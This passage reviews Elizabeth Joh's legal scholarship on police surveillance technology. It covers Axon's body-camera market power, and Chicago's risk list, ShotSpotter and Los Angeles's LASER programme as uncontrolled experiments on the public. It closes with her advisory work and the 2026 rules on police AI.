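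In her second example, body cameras, the influence came mainly through design and pricing. After a police officer killed Michael Brown in Ferguson, Missouri, in 2014, police chiefs rushed to buy cameras as proof of reform. Taser International, which already sold stun guns to nearly every department and renamed itself Axon in 2017, won about three-quarters of the market. Joh (2018) wrote in *Police Surveillance Machines* that "procurement was itself policymaking", because a department that buys a camera also accepts the manufacturer's decisions on policy questions, such as whether the camera can record secretly or whether a supervisor can switch it on remotely.

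In September 2016, police in Charlotte, North Carolina, shot and killed Keith Lamont Scott. A uniformed officer had switched on his body camera only about 45 seconds after arriving. The camera automatically kept the previous 30 seconds of video, but without sound, so nobody could check what the officers had said to Scott before they fired. Joh blames both the officer, who broke a department rule by not turning the camera on earlier, and the camera's design, because a different camera would have saved the sound anyway.

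Axon earns little from selling cameras compared with storing the video. In 2015 Birmingham, Alabama, paid about $180,000 for cameras as part of a five-year, $889,000 contract. Company representatives encouraged officials in Richmond, Virginia, to use an exemption from competitive bidding, and the city signed a $2.4 million contract without inviting other offers. In April 2017 Axon offered every American police department free cameras, software and storage for a year. In *Free Police Body Cameras Come With a Price*, Joh wrote that the offer was no great benefit to policing. A department that accepted it would have a year of video on Axon's system by the time it had to decide whether to pay.

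Her third example is Beware, a program that combined property records, recent purchases and social media posts into a "threat score" for a person whom officers were about to meet. An officer might approach with a drawn gun because of this score, but neither the police nor the person knew how it was calculated, because the program's maker treated the formula as a trade secret.

Joh proposed mostly local remedies. In 2013 Seattle became the first city to require its departments to get approval before buying surveillance equipment, and Santa Clara County and Oakland, both in California, took similar steps. Such rules can stop secret purchases, but they don't give a city a better choice of cameras.

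### One company for everything

In *The Harms of Police Surveillance Technology Monopolies* (2022; first version circulated in 2021), Joh and Joo consider what would happen if one company supplied most departments with a complete system of cameras, storage, records and drones. Leaving such a system is expensive because a department has to retrain its staff, replace the equipment and either convert years of old video or keep paying the old supplier for access to it. An executive at Safariland called Axon's offer of free cameras a "Venus flytrap". Safariland competes with Axon, but events in Las Cruces, New Mexico, support the description. In 2020 the city gave Axon a contract without competitive bidding, partly because it already used Axon's cameras and software, though it cited no figures for the cost of switching.

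Joh and Joo doubt that antitrust law would help. American courts mainly ask whether a monopoly harms customers through high prices, poor quality or lack of choice. Here the customers are police departments, not the people in the videos, so a monopoly that sold departments better software for less money could be legal even if it let one company decide how the police record the public.

In 2018 Axon bought Vievu, the Safariland division that had undercut Axon to win the New York police contract. In the main test case, the Federal Trade Commission challenged the purchase in 2020, alleging that Axon had since raised prices substantially. Axon argued that the commission's structure was unconstitutional. In 2023 the Supreme Court allowed Axon to take that argument straight to a federal court, and the commission dropped the case a few months later, before any ruling on the merger. Joh and Joo had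 warned that delay would make the merger harder to undo.

The monopoly they feared has not arrived, however. In 2021 they saw only one serious competitor to Axon's full system, Motorola Solutions. *Surveillance Profits and the Police* (Stanley and Yu, 2026), a white paper for the American Civil Liberties Union, describes another, the licence plate camera company Flock. Axon and Flock ended their partnership in early 2025 and now sell many of the same things, including drones, plate readers and emergency call services. Competition may keep prices down when a department first chooses a supplier, but it will help less afterwards if both companies make it hard to leave.

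### From mall guards to doorbells

Joh's interest in private power over policing goes back to her dissertation and her 2004 to 2006 articles on private guards. Harris and Axon are a different case because public officers do the work and a private company controls the tools. The legal gap is similar, and public records laws generally don't cover the company either.

*A Gig Surveillance Economy* (2021) extends this theme to doorbell cameras and crime apps, where residents collect the information. Police ordinarily do not conduct a search when a homeowner chooses to give them a doorbell clip. A city that wanted a police camera on every porch would have to pay for the cameras and defend the plan in public, but residents who buy their own can give police much the same coverage without any vote. Ring, Amazon's doorbell company, stopped letting police request footage through its app in 2024, then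 brought the requests back in 2025 through a partnership with Axon.

### What the police get for their money

Axon says that buying from it without competitive bidding saves taxpayers' money and employees' time. In *The Corporate Shadow in Democratic Policing*, her 2021 article in *Science*, Joh grants that digital tools have brought successes that traditional policing might not have. She and Joo also cite a 2018 study of the Baltimore police by the National Police Foundation, a research group, which found computer systems that could not share information and records that staff had to type in by hand. About half of local departments have fewer than ten full-time officers, so they can hardly run a secure data centre. A shared system could also help supervisors spot patterns of misconduct.

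The Baltimore study shows how bad the old systems were, but not that an Axon subscription is good value. In 2020 the most expensive package cost $239 per officer per month for at least five years, or about $1.4 million over five years for a department of a hundred officers. According to the trade commission's complaint, prices had fallen while Vievu competed with Axon, and Axon admitted that it had identified no efficiencies when it decided to buy Vievu. The promised savings from automatic reports are also doubtful. In a randomised trial with the police in Manchester, New Hampshire, the criminologist Ian Adams and colleagues found in 2024 that officers who used Axon's software did not finish their reports any faster.

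The main benefit of police robots is safety. The advantages listed in *Regulating Police Robots* (2023) include keeping officers away from danger and reaching places that people cannot. These are good reasons to buy a robot for bomb disposal, but they don't settle whether it should carry a weapon.

Joh and Joo want cities to require products that can exchange data with competitors' systems, so that a department could switch suppliers without losing its records. Their model is the American space programme, which relied on a single joint venture for its larger rocket launches until NASA encouraged new companies such as SpaceX to enter the market. But NASA was one powerful customer with its own engineers. Joh and Joo acknowledge that thousands of small police departments have far less bargaining power, so they also want the federal government to help set data-sharing standards.

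## Police technology as an experiment on people, and her advice to official bodies

Police departments often buy new software with little evidence that it works beyond the supplier's claims. In 2011 *Time* magazine listed the crime prediction programme used by police in Santa Cruz, California, among the year's best inventions, but in 2020 the city became the first in America to ban predictive policing. In *Police Technology Experiments*, Joh (2025) argues that departments trying out such tools are experimenting on the people they police, and should accept some of the limits that scientists accept.

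### What counts as an experiment

Joh defines a police technology experiment as the use of an unproven automated system to watch people or intervene in their lives. A department that uses a tool partly to find out whether it works is testing it, even if nobody there calls it a test. A scientist would first write down a hypothesis that the results could refute, a protocol and a measure of success, but Joh finds that police usually do none of this. If a town buys software to predict burglaries and burglaries then fall by a tenth, the town can't credit the software without knowing what happened on similar streets where officers didn't use it.

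Because these tests involve people, Joh also draws on the ethics of medical and behavioural research. In the United States the main source is the Belmont Report of 1979. A national commission wrote it after the Tuskegee scandal, in which government doctors had left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades to study the disease. The report has three principles. Respect for persons means treating people as able to decide for themselves, which in a medical trial usually means asking for their consent. Beneficence means doing as much good and as little harm as possible. Justice concerns who carries the risks and who gets the benefits, and it would rule out testing on poor people a drug that only rich people will be able to buy.

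Consent is a poor fit for policing because a burglar would opt out of surveillance if he could, and a neighbourhood can't consent the way one person can. Joh's checklist leaves out individual consent and relies on weighing harms against benefits, with particular care for communities that the police have treated badly before.

In *Reckless Automation in Policing*, Joh (2022) had already looked at police automation as experimentation and turned to bioethics for guidance. The later article adds detailed cases and a procedure.

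Existing research rules would not help her much. They require outside review of federally funded studies on people, but they define research as a systematic investigation meant to produce general knowledge. A department that switches on a new tool to see what happens is not doing research by that definition, so a careless trial is less likely to need review than a careful one. Since a 2018 revision, the rules have also explicitly excluded information that criminal justice agencies collect solely for criminal investigations. Legislators or cities would have to write new rules for the police.

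### Chicago's list of people at risk

From 2012 to 2019 the Chicago police used a model called the Strategic Subject List to predict who would shoot someone, or be shot, in the next eighteen months. Everyone arrested at least once in a four-year period received a score from 0 to 500. The model took account of drug arrests, age at the latest arrest and whether the person had been shot before. It did not distinguish arrests from convictions, so an arrest could raise someone's score even if a court later acquitted them.

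Officers visited some people with high scores at home, delivered a letter about their record and warned them of the consequences of future violence. The plan also called for an offer of social services, but in 2016 only 26 people with scores attended a meeting about services, while the police arrested 280. District commanders could largely choose what to do about the people on their lists. Even if shootings had fallen, nobody could have known which measure caused the drop.

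Researchers from the RAND Corporation evaluated the 2013 pilot and found that it did not appear to reduce gun violence. The police kept the list until 2019, and neither they nor RAND evaluated the next four versions of the model. The city's inspector general later called the scores unreliable.

The RAND researchers found that the pilot may have helped police identify who was responsible for shootings. Joh mentions this only in a footnote, and it deserves more attention. A list that helped detectives find gunmen would be useful even if it prevented no shootings. But the researchers could not explain the effect, and a list of likely suspects needs a different justification from a list of people to warn and help. By Joh's own standards, the department should have treated the effect as a new hypothesis and tested it in the next version.

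### Fifty thousand gunshot alerts

In 2018 Chicago signed a three-year, $33 million contract for ShotSpotter, a system that listens for gunfire through sensors on buildings and street lights. Software picks out likely gunshots, the company's staff check the recordings, and the police send officers to the spot. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) examined 50,176 alerts that police answered between January 2020 and May 2021. Officers found evidence of a gun offence in 9.1% of cases, or about 4,500, and made an investigative stop linked to a possible gun offence in 2.1%.

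These figures do not mean that nine alerts in ten were false. Someone can fire a gun and leave before officers arrive, and officers can miss a shell casing in the dark. The supplier, since renamed SoundThinking, says in *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* that the inspector general audited how the police used the system, not how well it detects gunfire, and that the data were incomplete. The inspector general had acknowledged that a well-informed verdict on the system's value might not yet be possible.

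Joh overstates this evidence when she writes that the data showed ShotSpotter did not effectively address gun violence. The audit counted evidence of gun crimes, not whether shootings fell. Her suggested hypothesis, that the alerts would reduce gun violence, also leaves out the simpler purpose of reaching wounded people when nobody has called for help. But the supplier's reply supports her broader complaint. According to PBS's *Chicago watchdog harshly criticizes ShotSpotter system*, the inspector general said that police record-keeping obstructed any meaningful analysis. Chicago had used the system for three years under this contract without collecting the data needed to show whether it was worth the money.

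The audit also found an unplanned effect of the alerts. Chicago officers must write a report on each investigative stop, explaining why they were suspicious. In ten of the reports the inspector general sampled, or 13.9%, officers cited an area's history of alerts even though they were not responding to a particular one. A man walking home through such an area could seem more suspicious because sensors had picked up sounds there the month before.

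Joh would not count every arrest that follows an alert as a success. Officers sent to find a gunman may instead arrest someone for carrying drugs, and that arrest doesn't show whether the system reduces gun violence. The MacArthur Justice Center, a legal advocacy group, found that Chicago had placed the sensors in the twelve police districts with the highest proportions of Black and Hispanic residents. The city's most violent neighbourhoods are largely in the same areas, so the placement alone does not prove bias. But the residents with the most to gain from a working system were also subjected to needless police visits.

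Joh writes that the inspector general's findings should have ended the project, and that the city instead renewed the contract in August 2021. But CBS reported the renewal on 11 August, thirteen days before the inspector general published the findings. Her criticism better fits the 2023 extension, when the city already had them. Chicago let the contract expire in September 2024, after spending more than $53 million.

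### Points for being stopped in Los Angeles

The Los Angeles police ran a programme called Operation LASER from 2011 to 2019. Its designers compared it to surgery that removes a tumour and spares the healthy tissue around it. Analysts scored people, adding five points each for gang membership, parole or probation, an earlier handgun arrest and a violent crime on their record, and one point for every "quality police contact" in the previous two years. Each police area had to keep at least twelve high scorers on its list of "chronic offenders". Officers then sent these people letters, visited their homes and checked whether they had outstanding warrants.

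A man on probation for shoplifting would start with five points. If an officer stopped him every two weeks and filled in a card each time, he would have eleven points after twelve weeks and six stops, even if the officer found nothing. He would then rank above a man with a handgun arrest and a violent crime on his record, who would have only ten points because nobody had stopped him lately. The shoplifter's higher score would give officers a reason to watch him more closely.

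The sociologist Sarah Brayne, who studied the department, heard an officer describe doing almost exactly this, waiting two weeks and then stopping the same man for another point. Under *Whren*, jaywalking would be reason enough for such a stop. An officer could also just ask someone to stop and talk. The programme's documents never defined a quality contact. The city's inspector general was told informally that the underlying incident had to involve a gun. If so, most of these stops should have earned no points. Some officers did inflate scores, but the evidence does not show how often.

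LASER was supposed to make policing more objective, but its scores incorporated officers' choices of whom to stop and made those choices look like measurements. The program's stated purpose also changed over the years, and its data were so inconsistent that the inspector general found it difficult to tell whether it had reduced crime. Los Angeles ended the program in 2019, shortly after the inspector general's review.

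### Joh's remedy and the doubts about it

Joh would allow police experiments, but only after a review of whether a live test on the public is justified and whether the police could test the tool some other way. For example, a gunshot detection system could run for a few months without officers responding to its alerts, while analysts compared the alerts with emergency calls and hospital records. If a trial went ahead, the department would state a testable hypothesis, follow a protocol and collect data. It would then have to evaluate the results, including any unexpected harm, and stop if the trial had failed. Joh remarks that police would never test equipment critical to their own safety as casually as they test surveillance tools on communities.

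She concedes in a footnote that these are not strictly scientific experiments, since the police do not assign the technology at random. This hardly affects her ethical argument, because a person whom officers stop on a bad tip is harmed with or without a control group. The lack of random assignment matters more for the evaluation she wants, because shootings rise and fall for many reasons and a department would need a good comparison to learn much from a trial. The randomised test of Axon's report-writing software in Manchester, New Hampshire, shows that a local police department can make such a comparison.

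Jessica Eaglin, a law professor, reviewed the article in November 2025 for Jotwell, an online journal in which legal scholars recommend recent work. She praised it for asking what changes when lawyers treat a police tool as science and not just as technology. But she was not convinced that police departments would behave differently, particularly towards Black and Brown communities. She wrote that science has long been used as a tool of subordination, and that bioethical rules often exist because researchers abused those same communities.

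Chicago's experience supports her doubt. The police there called the Strategic Subject List "experimental research" and had outside researchers evaluate the pilot, but they continued with the list after a discouraging result. Los Angeles is somewhat more encouraging, since LASER ended soon after an outside review. The difference suggests that Joh's remedy depends on someone having the power to stop a failed trial, and she does not settle who that should be. As she notes, many cities have no inspector general, and existing ones do not check every new tool.

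### Evidence to the House of Lords

Joh had described the problem in similar words in September 2021, when she spoke by video link to the House of Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee, which was studying new technology in the justice system of England and Wales. She called the United States "the wild west", with "outright experimentation" by thousands of separate police forces, according to the committee's transcript, *New technologies and the application of the law* (2021). She also told the peers that body cameras had exposed some cases of excessive force and made the police more accountable, though departments had adopted them before settling the rules.

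She mainly recommended national regulation. Dozens of American cities had written their own rules, with some success, but she thought this city-by-city approach was a poor example for another country. She also urged the committee to look beyond government, because American agencies that would need a warrant to collect phone location data could buy similar data from a company.

Lord Dholakia asked when people and machines work badly together. Joh described the case of Robert Williams, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested for shoplifting. Police ran an image from the shop's security camera through facial recognition software, which suggested Williams as a possible match. They put his photo in a line-up and showed it to the shop's security manager, who picked him. The line-up looked like an independent check but was a poor one, because the software had suggested Williams because he resembled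 the man in the image. When Detroit settled his lawsuit in 2024, its police agreed not to arrest anyone based solely on a facial recognition result or on a line-up that directly followed one.

When asked whether any technology should be off limits, Joh named none that was imminent but repeated her concern about robots that act on automated decisions. She also predicted that California's temporary ban on some police uses of facial recognition would not last long, and it expired at the start of 2023.

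The House of Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee published its report, *Technology rules?*, on 30 March 2022. UC Davis School of Law announced Joh's part in it in *House of Lords Committee Quotes Professor Joh Extensively*. The report quoted her remark that "no free offer is ever truly free" in its discussion of suppliers' discounts. Its passage on fair trials quoted her point that defendants often can't find out which technologies led the police to them, and so can't challenge the results.

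The report also called the British situation "a new Wild West". That echoes Joh, but it is a common phrase, and the committee had heard 20 witnesses and read 55 written submissions, so its conclusions can't be credited to her alone. The committee worried that each of the 43 police forces could buy whatever tools it liked from vendors whose claims were "often untested and unproven", words a peer quoted in Parallel Parliament's *Technology Rules* (2022). The committee wanted legislation, a register of police algorithms and a "kitemark" to certify their quality, according to UK Parliament's *Police use of advanced technologies must not undermine human rights*. AIhub's *New technologies in the justice system* (2022) also reports a proposal for a single national body.

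A kitemark would help a force that can't test software itself, but it would not replace a local trial. Colin Gavaghan, a New Zealand law professor who gave evidence alongside Joh, said that police there had tried a facial recognition system that did badly on New Zealand faces, particularly Māori and Pacific ones. He also described a trial of software that predicts where crime will happen, in which New Zealand police fed back only crimes reported by the public, leaving out those officers had found themselves, to weaken the kind of loop that distorted LASER. The third witness, Rosamunde Van Brakel, recommended watching an ethics committee that the West Midlands Police had set up to assess new technologies. Such a committee could carry out the advance review that Joh later proposed, although a force can ignore reviewers it appoints itself.

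### Facial recognition and the University of California

Joh also served on a committee of the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, that published a study of facial recognition in January 2024. The committee considered a complete ban impractical but urged the federal government to act promptly and to consider legislation on privacy, fairness and civil liberties. It recommended that the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security convene a working group to write standards for police use. It also recommended training the people who operate the systems and limiting federal grants to police who meet set standards. These recommendations were the whole committee's, though Joh had suggested using grants in much the same way to control police robots.

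In 2020 and 2021 Joh served on the University of California's presidential working group on artificial intelligence. The university runs its own police departments and hospitals, and the group studied policing, health, hiring and student life. In its October 2021 report, the group called for the university to assess the risks of AI tools when it buys them and throughout their use, and to keep a public database of the riskier ones. Joh later asked city police for a similar review, though a university has the advantage of being able to impose one on its own departments.

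### Rules on police AI in 2026

In her article of 31 January 2025, Joh wrote that no comprehensive federal rules covered police use of these technologies, or AI more broadly. Congress has still not passed any. She found some support in the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a 2022 White House paper which suggested that some new uses of AI on sensitive data might amount to experiments on human subjects. She noted that it did not discuss policing in detail. The paper never had legal force, and the Trump administration had removed it from the White House website by the time her article came out.

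In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its effects and stop using tools that do not comply, unless an official grants a waiver. The category includes many law enforcement uses. These rules come close to what Joh wants, but they apply to agencies such as the FBI and not to the city and county forces that do most American policing.

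State laws mostly deal with one technology at a time. Since October 2024 Maryland has limited police facial recognition to serious crimes, and a match can't be the only basis for an arrest. Since January 2026 California has required police to disclose when they used AI to write a report and to keep the first draft, so a defence lawyer can compare the software's account with the officer's. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. He also proposed a federal law to override them, except for rules on how states themselves buy and use AI.

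These state rules control the use of a tool or require its disclosure, but they don't require proof that it works. Washington State came closer to Joh's proposal five years before she published it. Its 2020 facial recognition law requires public agencies to publish a report on a system and hold community meetings before using it, and to test it in realistic conditions before relying on it for important decisions about people. The law covers only facial recognition, so it would not have applied to Chicago's gunshot sensors or the points list in Los Angeles.
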